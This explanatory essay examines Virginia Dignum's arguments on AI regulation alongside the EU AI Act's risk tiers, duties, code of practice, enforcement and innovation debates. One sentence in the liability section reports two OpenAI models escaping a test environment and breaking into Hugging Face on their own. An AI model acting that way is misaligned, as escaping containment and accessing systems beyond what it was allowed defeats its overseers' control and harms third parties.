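# Virginia Dignum on AI regulation and the EU AI Act

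## Dignum's part in European AI policy and what the AI Act requires

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden. In 2018 she joined the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI, and she has since argued for binding rules on AI in papers, essays and a book. The European Union's rules are in Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act bases legal duties on how much harm a use of AI could do, which lawyers call the risk-based approach, and adds separate duties for the large models that many products run on.

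### From ethics guidelines to a law

Dignum studies how to specify ethical and social principles for autonomous systems, and how to verify and monitor that the systems follow them, according to Loughborough University's *Professor Virginia Dignum*. Her policy work began with statements of principles. In 2018 she and twelve others wrote the AI4People framework, in a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The framework took four principles from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just) and added a fifth, explicability, which means that people should be able to understand how a system works and find out who is accountable for it.

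The Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in the same year, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. In April 2019 the group published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) observe that the non-binding guidelines of those years raised awareness of AI's risks but had limited practical effect because they created no legal obligations. They present the AI Act as the EU's response to that gap.

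AI4People and the guidelines were both written by groups, and neither shows which passages Dignum wrote or would have written differently. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that some of the expert group's own members criticised it, describing industry pressure that led the group to drop terms such as "red lines" from its recommendations. That episode would be an obvious argument for law over voluntary principles, but Dignum does not use it in either of the two 2022 papers setting out her views on governance.

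Her recorded comments on the move to law start in February 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper that announced legislation but did not yet propose any. In *First analysis of the EU whitepaper on AI*, another joint text, Dignum, Muller and Theodorou (2020) welcomed the attention to governance and added that governance has to begin with a clear understanding of what is being governed.

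Two years later, Dignum (2022) wrote in her own name about the Commission's draft in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*. She observed that the draft turned most of the seven requirements into specific requirements for high-risk applications, and she called the risk-based approach "the right direction to take". But she thought the draft did not deal explicitly with inclusion, non-discrimination and fairness, and that checks on datasets would not be enough to prevent unfair outcomes. She also listed technical standards, impact assessments, professional codes of conduct and public education as instruments alongside law, and thought a combination very likely.

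Dignum's tone was firmer by mid-2023. In *Future-proofing AI*, an essay she wrote after a European Parliament vote on the Act, she asked for "Not just nice words about which principles AI should follow, but concrete solutions." She listed technical requirements on transparency and explainability, audits of the organisations that deploy AI, and "maybe" demands on the expertise of the people who use it. She drew comparisons with medicines, which companies must test before release, and with driving licences.

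Recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's final *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that the common rules for high-risk systems should "take into account" the expert group's 2019 guidelines. A recital explains a law but creates no duties. Recital 7 is good evidence that the guidelines influenced the Act, but it doesn't show what any single member of the group contributed.

The Act took a little over three years to pass:

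- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council, which represents the national governments, adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- 9 December 2023: negotiators for Parliament and Council reach a deal.
- 13 March and 21 May 2024: Parliament and then the Council approve the text.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

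Most of these dates come from European Sources Online, a documentation service. In the June vote, Parliament approved its mandate for negotiations on the Act, and the text changed again before it became law. Dignum describes that vote in her 2023 essay as Parliament's approval of the Act itself.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also appointed Dignum to his High-Level Advisory Body on AI. In Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023), she says that global governance should build on existing regional rules and that she wants a debate without "fear mongering or down-playing". According to her biography at ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, she is also a founder of ALLAI, a Dutch alliance for responsible AI, and leads the AI Policy Lab in Umeå.

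### What she means by responsible AI

"Responsible Artificial Intelligence" is the title of Dignum's 2019 book and the main title of a 2022 paper. In the paper, she argues that responsible AI demands more of the people and organisations involved, and she rejects the reading that it transfers responsibility to machines. People and organisations answer both for what their AI applications do and for having chosen AI for the task at all (Dignum, 2022). Her argument rests on her view of AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem", in which software cannot be judged apart from the people who build it, choose its data, buy it and live with its results, and only those people can take responsibility.

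Her older formula combines accountability, responsibility and transparency, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes her definitions. Accountability is the need to explain and justify decisions and actions to users and others. Responsibility falls on developers and organisations, who should build legal and moral values into the technology at every stage. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce how a system decides and learns, and it extends to the governance of the system's data. The definition of accountability is loosely worded and could mean that the system itself does the explaining. The 2022 papers make clear that people and organisations are accountable, whatever explanations a system produces.

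Her latest book, *The AI Paradox* (2026), presents the same idea to general readers and includes a chapter called "The regulation paradox". In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026), she says, "AI is not inevitable. It is a choice," and counts regulation among the things that shape AI.

The definition lacks a division of labour. If a bank buys a flawed credit-scoring tool, both the bank and the toolmaker are "organisations involved". The principle alone does not settle which of them should have done what, so a statute has to specify each one's duties.

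### How the Act divides AI by risk

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Commentators usually sort the Act's rules into four risk levels.

| Risk level | Example | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|
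| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated setting as a result | Ban (Article 5) |
| High | Software that ranks job applicants | Requirements before sale and during use (chiefly Articles 6 to 27) |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No special duties; voluntary codes of conduct |

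The levels can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants has to meet the transparency duty and the high-risk requirements together.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. In both cases the classification depends on what the system is for, so the same statistical technique can be high-risk in a recruitment office and minimal-risk in a warehouse.

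General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly, because a model that can draft a poem or assess a loan application has no single purpose to classify. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter for them. Lawmakers added one later, as Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, after a dispute in 2023 over what were then called foundation models. The duties in that chapter apply regardless of how the model is used. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Some of these duties have exemptions for open-source models.

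An extra tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do damage across the EU market. The Act presumes a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them from theft and tampering. Both sets of duties have applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

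### Providers, deployers and authorities

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers or deployers, and the providers' duties are heavier. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work, so a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. The Act divides accountability for the same system between the organisation that made it and the organisation that chose to use it, which Dignum's principle could not do alone.

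Enforcement is split as well. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that already removes unsafe toys and appliances from sale in Europe, are mostly responsible for AI systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety, which explains why a law about fundamental rights uses CE marks and declarations of conformity. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, which can also supervise an AI system when one company provides both the system and its underlying model. Fines for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most other duties, the limit is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

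### One hiring tool from design to use

If a software company builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a retail chain buys it, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

The provider first has to classify its product. Annex III covers systems for the recruitment or selection of people because, according to the European Commission's guidance, they may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. There are exceptions for modest tasks, including a "narrow procedural task", which might cover a program that only converts CVs into one file format. But *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. The ranking tool therefore can't use the exceptions, because it profiles applicants by scoring their likely performance.

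The provider must run a risk-management process throughout the tool's life and examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. This partly addresses Dignum's complaint about the draft, but mainly at the level of data, where she thought a remedy would be insufficient. The tool must also log its operation, come with usable instructions, be suitably accurate, and allow a person to oversee it and override its output.

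Before selling the tool, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act. For hiring tools this is an internal procedure, so no outside body has to examine the product. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company must give the provider enough documentation to complete these steps properly.

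Now the retailer takes over. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the page that sets out deployers' duties, it must:

- use the tool according to the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them, and tell its own workers and their representatives if the system will affect them too;
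- suspend the tool and alert the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The rule on competent overseers is close to what Dignum tentatively called for in 2023. Her other idea, that an organisation is responsible for the decision to use AI in the first place, has a weaker counterpart in Article 27, which requires public bodies and some private deployers, but not ordinary private employers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

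A retailer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants may have more duties than one that uses a specialist product. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's obligations.

The rejected applicant has two rights under the Act. Article 85 lets her complain to the market surveillance authority. If the decision significantly affects her, Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation from the retailer of the tool's role in it. The Act doesn't give her compensation, which she would have to seek under other law. The provider must keep monitoring the tool after the sale, correct it if it doesn't comply with the Act, and report serious incidents.

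Almost none of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For hiring tools they now start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. Until then the applicant depends on older rules, whose importance Dignum stressed in 2022 when she wrote that AI does not operate in "a lawless space". National discrimination law covers the retailer's hiring decisions whether or not software made them, and the General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions made without human involvement.

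## What the law should cover: uses, definitions and general-purpose models

In her 2023 essay for the *Progressive Post*, Dignum repeated her point that AI does not operate in a lawless space. She also argued that people harmed by a wrong automated decision need someone to correct it, whatever technology produced it, and that the danger of a system depends on its use. Not all of these claims support the law that the EU passed, although they all sound like common sense.

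### What existing law already does

The claim about existing law is the easiest to defend. Discrimination law already covers hiring decisions that software makes, and a hospital's diagnostic program must meet medical device rules. In 2020, Dignum and colleagues credited the Commission's White Paper with ending the argument over whether to regulate AI at all, because the Commission accepted in it that existing law and fundamental rights applied.

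Opponents of new rules can also cite the many laws that already apply and ask why another is needed. Dignum replied only that helping people to understand and integrate the existing frameworks is "as important as introducing more regulation", and she did not name an existing law that fails.

The hiring tool shows the gap better than her essay does. Discrimination law lets rejected applicants bring a claim afterwards if they suspect discrimination and can find evidence of it, but it doesn't make the toolmaker test the product before selling it. For high-risk systems, the AI Act mainly adds duties that apply before sale. It needs a definition of AI because companies have to know in advance which products those duties cover.

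### The spreadsheet test

Dignum warned against too narrow an idea of what an AI system is, writing that it makes no difference to the people affected by an error whether the decision came from "a sophisticated AI algorithm or a simple spreadsheet".

The Act's definition of an AI system depends on inference, and Recital 12 leaves out software that only executes rules people have defined. Suppose the retailer drops its CV-ranking tool and a manager builds a spreadsheet instead, with two points for a degree and one point off for each year out of work. The formula penalises mothers who stayed at home with young children, much as a badly trained model might. But it falls outside the definition, so the Act doesn't require anyone to check it for bias or keep logs, and the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

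Taken literally, the spreadsheet argument supports a wider law on automated decisions. The EU already has part of one in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which makes no distinction between kinds of software. But Article 22 restricts only decisions made without human involvement, so it may not cover a manager who properly reviews the ranking before rejecting anyone. In the essay, Dignum concluded only that a narrow understanding of AI "will not improve public trust". She did not call for a general law on automated decisions.

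The Act's narrower scope has a reasonable defence, part of which comes from Dignum herself. A right to have errors corrected can be the same for every technology, but testing before sale is expensive, and lawmakers can reserve it for systems whose errors are hard to find by looking. Anyone who opens the manager's spreadsheet can see the penalty for years out of work, whereas in a trained model the same penalty may be spread over millions of numerical weights. In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Dignum said that AI built on rules, relations and causality is "much more transparent and amenable to regulation and governance" than AI built on data. She was reminding listeners that alternatives to today's models exist, and she proposed no change to the Act. If she is right, however, lawmakers have a reason to put heavier advance duties on data-driven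 systems. The spreadsheet comparison would then be a good argument for offering the same remedies whatever the technology, but not for requiring the same tests.

### Why AI is hard to define

In 2020, Dignum and colleagues warned that organisations could escape rules for AI by claiming that a product was "dumb" software. They also thought that the White Paper's definition of AI was too wide and too narrow. It was too wide because "data and algorithms" describes every program, and too narrow because its emphasis on data left out expert systems, which reason from rules supplied by specialists.

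Their own description had a similar fault. They described AI as autonomous, statistical in its results, adaptable as it learns, and interactive. A classic expert system is neither statistical nor adaptive, so this would exclude the programs they wanted to include. The final Act does better because it treats adaptation as optional, and Recital 12 counts reasoning from encoded knowledge as a form of inference.

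By 2026 Dignum was treating the difficulty of defining AI as permanent. One chapter of *The AI Paradox* describes what she calls the agreement paradox, that "the more we explore AI, the harder it becomes to agree on its definition" (quoted in Tarnoff's 2026 review of the book in *The Nation*, *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*). In the Carnegie Council interview she explained that people tend to reserve the term "AI" for whatever machines can't do yet, so chess programs and spam filters lost the name once they became ordinary. She added that many people now equate AI with generative AI, which produces text and images, and then judge the whole field by it.

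These shifts make public debate confusing, but they matter less for a statute, which can fix a definition. A spam filter that learned from examples remains an AI system under the Act, with no special duties. Applying that definition to a particular product is harder. Tomić and Štimac (2025) argue in *Pinning Down an Octopus* that the EU's approach is mainly conceptual and serves to establish jurisdiction, and they look for a definition that works in practice.

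Dignum cares less about how AI is defined than about the fact that it is an artefact. Under any definition, she argues, people build it, so "we control and are responsible for its trajectory and choices". Tarnoff disputes the part about control. He argues that a mechanic can open up a car and see how it works, but the makers of a large language model can't say precisely why it gave a particular answer, so building something doesn't guarantee understanding it. This is a fair objection to the claim of control, but a weaker one to the claim of responsibility. Manufacturers are responsible for medicines even when nobody fully understands how they work, which is one reason why the law requires trials. Dignum made the comparison with medicines herself in 2023. Tarnoff proposes confining AI to certain spheres and functions, which would also mean regulating uses.

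### A model with no fixed use

Dignum wrote that generative models can do many things with varying risks, and that summarising a newspaper article is very different from giving medical advice. The Act's list of high-risk uses follows the same logic, and is closer to what she wanted than the Commission's White Paper was. The White Paper proposed, with some exceptions, to count a system as high-risk only if both the sector and the use were risky. Dignum and colleagues objected that targeted advertising, search engines and film recommendations would not count as high-risk, since advertising and entertainment look like harmless sectors. The Act's list, Annex III, still omits search engines and film recommendations, and includes targeted advertising only for job adverts.

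Her newspaper example also shows the weak point of a use-based law. A developer may sell access to the same model to a news website and to a company that makes software for clinics. If duties depend on the intended purpose, the software company has all of them and the developer, who had no particular use in mind, has none.

In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (April 2023) argued that this was a bad division of labour. Dignum did not sign the brief, so it isn't evidence of her views, but it explains the problem clearly. They pointed out that the Commission's 2021 proposal effectively exempted developers whose models had no predetermined use. Yet the companies that build on a model usually can't examine its training data or find out what its developer failed to test. Some faults also carry over to every product built on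 the model. It may reproduce private phone numbers or medical documents from its training data, or generate hate speech, whether the product is a poetry app or a recruitment tool.

The Council's version of the Act did include duties for developers of general-purpose models, but a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this to privacy notices, which rarely inform people. They feared that large companies would use a standard disclaimer to pass liability to smaller ones.

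Their claim that only changes to the model itself can address such harms is overstated, because the clinic's supplier can filter the model's answers or restrict the questions it accepts. But the supplier would be choosing filters without knowing what is in the training data, and every other customer would have to repeat the work. How bad a failure is depends largely on the use, as Dignum says, but for many failures the developer is the one able to prevent it.

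### The letter of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy took the opposite side late in the negotiations. In a joint paper in November 2023, they argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models.

On 26 November, Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, the president of the AI4People Institute, replied with the institute's open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023). Dignum was one of sixteen co-signatories. Her signature shows that she supported the letter's position, but she might have put the reasoning differently.

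The signatories held that codes of conduct, "even when mandatory, are insufficient and often ineffective". They gave several reasons:

- Companies that regulate themselves may put profit before public safety.
- It was unclear who would monitor the codes, how, and with what accountability.
- A company that skimps on its code saves money, at the expense of competitors that take theirs seriously.
- Companies would not know whether they might still face fines or lose access to the market, and lawmakers might have to add direct rules later with less parliamentary debate.
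- If each company or sector wrote its own rules, the resulting patchwork would cost more to supervise and more to follow.

They also argued that regulation helps innovation.

Most of these are good objections to codes that companies write and nobody enforces, but they are weaker against a mandatory code. If a regulator approved one common text, checked compliance and fined offenders, the worries about monitoring, free-riding and patchwork rules would mostly disappear, and the signatories did not explain what would still be wrong. They also worded their request oddly, asking for the Act to be approved "in its original form" when the Commission's original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Presumably they meant the Act without the three governments' change, since they ended by asking for a compromise that would preserve its "integrity and ambition".

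At first sight, Dignum's view that risk depends on use seems to support the three governments' position better than it supports the letter. If medical advice is the dangerous use, the law could regulate the company that sells it and leave the model alone.

The two positions are compatible, because the letter is mostly about who should write and enforce the rules. Someone can believe that harm arises in use and still not trust developers to police themselves. Some months before the letter, Dignum had also worried in the essay that a couple of mostly private organisations were gaining control of large AI systems. She rejected the talk of existential risk and wrote that "we are losing control on those that develop and exploit AI", which includes developers as well as users.

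The tier for models with systemic risk is harder to reconcile with her example, because the Act assigns models to it by capability, regardless of how anyone uses them. Neither the essay nor the letter contains an argument for such a tier. Gebru and colleagues come closer to one when they argue that no single body can imagine every use of an adaptable model, so regulators and developers should also look for risks in the model itself.

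### Legal duties and a code of practice

The three governments had wanted a code instead of law, but the final Act put binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models and added a code of practice as one way to meet them.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code in four working groups, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025. The law firm Covington describes its three chapters in *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European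 Commission's *General FAQ*.

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act. Euronews reported that Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

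The EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies have an incentive to sign it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that decline to sign still have the same legal duties.

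The code leaves room for some self-regulation, because each signatory with a systemic-risk model writes its own safety and security framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one part of this, the commitment on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The provider has to divide up four jobs and describe the division in its framework. The jobs are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. The report identifies this measure as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification, which suggests companies have had a good deal of room to interpret it.

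This differs from the codes in the 2023 letter because a public authority can now check the company's work. It could do little in the first year, because the Commission's powers to enforce the duties began only on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) describes these powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrective measures, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

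The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). So the answer to the letter's question about who would monitor the companies is the Commission, through its AI Office, although it is too early to judge how well it does this.

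Dignum does not appear to have commented publicly on the code, but her earlier texts suggest that she could accept it. In 2022 she listed professional codes among the instruments that might work alongside law, and the letter she signed a year later opposed codes as a substitute for law. She might well object, however, to how much the companies still decide for themselves.

### Liability and capabilities that nobody foresaw

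Sorting AI by risk determines what companies must do beforehand but leaves open who pays when something goes wrong, which critics can fairly call a large omission. A company might complete every step in the Act and still sell a tool that injures someone.

The usual reply is that compensation belongs in other laws. Dignum and colleagues roughly agreed in 2020, when they approved of the Commission's position that existing liability rules apply to AI and of its plan to adapt them. The EU has carried out part of that plan by revising its Product Liability Directive, which now covers software, including AI, and lets people claim for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but discrimination alone is not enough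 for a claim. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool still has to rely on national law, and may struggle to prove what happened inside the system. A separate directive on AI liability would have made the proof easier, but the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. The reply is therefore sound in principle but incomplete for wrong decisions like the one in Dignum's spreadsheet example.

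Another objection is that no law can anticipate what AI will be able to do. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025) lists the speed of change among the main obstacles for EU regulators. Dignum acknowledged the problem, citing a 2021 Commission study of genetic technology which found that legislation that can't keep pace with science causes legal uncertainty and implementation problems. ChatGPT, for example, came out in November 2022, before lawmakers had finished the AI Act.

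The Act's defenders can answer that it doesn't need to predict particular capabilities. The Jacques Delors Institute counts its technology-neutral definition and risk-based approach as strengths. The Commission can add uses to Annex III and change the computing threshold without a new law, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to dangers nobody had thought of in 2024. Bryson (2025), who advised on the Act from its earliest stages and so isn't a neutral judge, calls it "a rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation*.

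Flexible wording only helps if the authorities learn of problems in time. According to Gao, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU found out about the incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce it for another few weeks.

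## Whether regulation slows innovation

Companies will have to spend time and money complying with the AI Act before they can sell a high-risk system in Europe, and critics expect fewer new products as a result. Dignum has argued since 2023 that regulation can help innovation. Sometimes she means that it will produce more innovation and sometimes that it will produce better innovation, and the evidence for each claim is different.

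### The steppingstone argument

In her 2023 essay, Dignum called regulation "a powerful steppingstone for innovation" and compared it to a beacon that signals "the expected ambitions of innovation". For example, if the law requires the hiring tool to keep logs and let a person overrule it, engineers can design those features from the start, and investors know what a legal product will look like. A rule is much less useful to them if it is vague or arrives after the product is finished.

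She also rejected the picture of AI development as an arms race with "a singular finish line", which politicians often use. According to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025), US Vice President JD Vance warned the EU that it was "late to the race" because of its digital regulations. Dignum argued that AI can develop in more than one direction, so a country that is slow to build today's kind of chatbot may be ahead in something more useful. She also argued that haste leaves too little room for long-term research into what AI does to people and how to improve it. In her 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, she questioned the emphasis on speed, asking when people would benefit from "more purposeful and slow development".

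This is a good but incomplete reply to Vance, because companies can race even without a finish line. The first to sell a useful product may gain customers and money to spend on its next product, so being late is a disadvantage even when several directions are worth exploring.

Because she rejected the AI race, Dignum concluded that the main job of regulation "at this stage" is to encourage exploration, so that people develop "responsible, sustainable, trustworthy alternatives" to current AI. The AI Act does a little of this. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and it requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under an authority's supervision. But most of the Act sets minimum conditions for sale, so a company gets no extra benefit under the law for building a hiring tool that is fairer than the Act requires.

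The open letter that Dignum co-signed in November 2023 adds an argument about competition. The AI4People Institute and its co-signatories warned that without common rules "only powerful and well-funded companies will succeed", and that companies need to know in advance which products they may sell. They concluded that "it is only through regulation and hence fair competition that innovation can flourish", a much stronger claim than any in Dignum's essay. The signatories also feared that an indecisive EU would lose "its competitive edge to countries like the US and China", which sounds much like the race narrative she had rejected a few months earlier. She may have accepted the phrase to support the letter's main demand.

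### Brakes and red flags

In *The AI Paradox*, Dignum calls the claim that responsible innovation needs regulation the "regulation paradox". This claim is narrower than the letter's because it concerns only responsible innovation. The reviewer Brian Clegg said he couldn't see why it was a paradox.

Dignum also argues in the book that regulation lets innovation grow, "just as brakes and safety measures allow cars to go faster", a line Tarnoff quotes in his review. She reasons that if nobody governs AI, people may lose trust in it and adopt it slowly or reject it.

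Whether the comparison to brakes holds depends on the rule. AEI (2024), a free-market think tank in Washington, notes that nineteenth-century laws required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every motor car, which kept it to walking pace. Brakes and red flags were both safety measures, but only brakes made fast driving practical. Critics of the AI Act think most of its rules are like the red-flag laws, and the comparison to brakes is not evidence against that view.

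Tarnoff, by contrast, objects that it is unwise to adopt policies that promise to help the industry spread large language models everywhere. Dignum's call for slow development suggests she has some sympathy for this view. But if speed is the wrong measure, making innovation faster doesn't count in regulation's favor. She could reply that the brakes argument is meant for people who care about speed, or that rules delay each product but widen its use later. The second reply is a prediction and needs evidence.

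### LED lamps, fair trade and green energy

Dignum's examples in the essay are green energy, fair trade and LED lamps, which she described as "exploratory innovations" that led to higher standards. By that description, the innovations came before the standards, but for regulation to be a steppingstone to innovation, the standards would have to come first.

Regulation and innovation influenced each other in the case of LED lamps. In the early 1990s, researchers in Japan developed the bright blue LEDs that white LED lamps depend on. The EU began to phase out incandescent bulbs in 2009 by setting minimum efficiency levels. Many shoppers bought compact fluorescent or halogen lamps at first, because LED lamps were still expensive. As LEDs improved, the EU could tighten the rules, and in 2018 it removed most halogen bulbs from sale. The earlier rule also meant that anyone who could make a more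 efficient lamp could expect a market for it. The law probably helped LEDs to spread, though falling prices would have led some people to switch anyway.

The rule for lamps set a clearer target than the AI Act does. Anyone can measure how much light a lamp gives for the electricity it uses, so manufacturers knew exactly what to aim for and could choose their own technology. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, and companies depend on technical standards to find out what those words mean for a hiring tool.

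Fair trade is the weakest example because it is largely voluntary. Private organisations set the conditions, coffee sellers decide whether to apply for the label, and shoppers decide whether to pay extra. Fair trade therefore shows that responsible alternatives can appear without a law. It is closer to the codes of conduct that Dignum and her co-signatories called insufficient, although it has outside inspectors. Most coffee is still sold without the label, which is a fair argument for binding rules, but Dignum does not make it.

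Green energy is a better example, although governments supported it mainly with money. From 2000, German law guaranteed producers of renewable electricity a fixed price, usually above the market rate. This gave solar panel manufacturers a dependable market, whereas the AI Act does not guarantee demand for AI products.

A more general argument, which Dignum doesn't cite, supports her view. In the 1990s the economist Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules can push companies into improvements they had overlooked. That can happen, but it doesn't follow that it usually does. Larouche and Yu write in *Between Permission and Protection* (2025) that legal scholarship has no sound theory of how law and innovation are related.

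### When the law falls behind

Dignum accepts that regulation can do harm. She wrote that it should guide research "without stifling progress" and that the legislation must not become "a burden in the development process". As evidence, she cited the Commission's 2021 study of how the law had lagged behind genetic technology.

The history behind that study makes the warning clearer than her essay does. The EU passed its main law on genetically modified organisms in 2001, about a decade before scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law covered organisms made with newer techniques such as CRISPR. Plant breeders then faced the full approval procedure even for small changes that could have arisen naturally. The problem came from applying an old rule to a new method, and the AI Act could cause the same problem if its definitions or computing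 threshold become outdated.

Lawmakers can revise the rules. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, and treats later revisions as a normal part of governing a changing technology. But frequent revision weakens the certainty that the 2023 signatories promised to companies. When the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, a company that had already paid to comply was at a disadvantage to a competitor that had waited. Dignum wants rules that are both predictable and up to date, but she hasn't explained how much of one she would give up for the other.

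### The Draghi report and small companies

The best-known case against the EU's approach comes from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the Commission in 2024. Collison's *Draghi on Europe* reproduces the main passage on technology. Draghi counted around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators active in digital networks across the EU. He complained that many of these laws dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible harm, and gave the AI Act's computing threshold as an example. Lawfare reports that more than half of Europe's small and medium-sized companies name regulatory obstacles and administrative burdens as their greatest challenge, but that figure is for regulation in general and doesn't measure the effect of the AI Act.

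Compliance is harder for small companies to afford because much of its cost is fixed. Testing and documenting a hiring tool takes about the same work whether ten employers buy it or ten thousand. A hypothetical cost of €200,000 would take 20% of annual revenue from a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.02% from a company with sales of €1 billion. This is a serious problem for the letter's claim about fair competition, because common rules can protect large companies from small ones even as they stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones. The Act reduces the disadvantage, but doesn't remove it, by giving small companies simpler paperwork and free access to sandboxes.

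Meyers (2025), of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, writes that influential 2024 reports, including Draghi's, repeated many businesses' complaints that EU regulation is too complex, cumbersome and uncertain, and called for simpler digital laws. The centre's members include Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the question.

Draghi criticised the EU's privacy and AI laws more harshly in speech than in his report. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, quoted him as saying of them that "we are killing our companies". The AI Act had been in force for six weeks, and almost none of its duties applied yet, so he can't have been describing effects already observed. In the report he called the aims of both laws praiseworthy, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, and objected to their complexity and overlaps. The provider of the hiring tool, for example, handles applicants'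 personal data, so it may have to satisfy a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority about some of the same risks. Dignum had asked for better "integration" of existing laws a year earlier, and she and Draghi agree on this point.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

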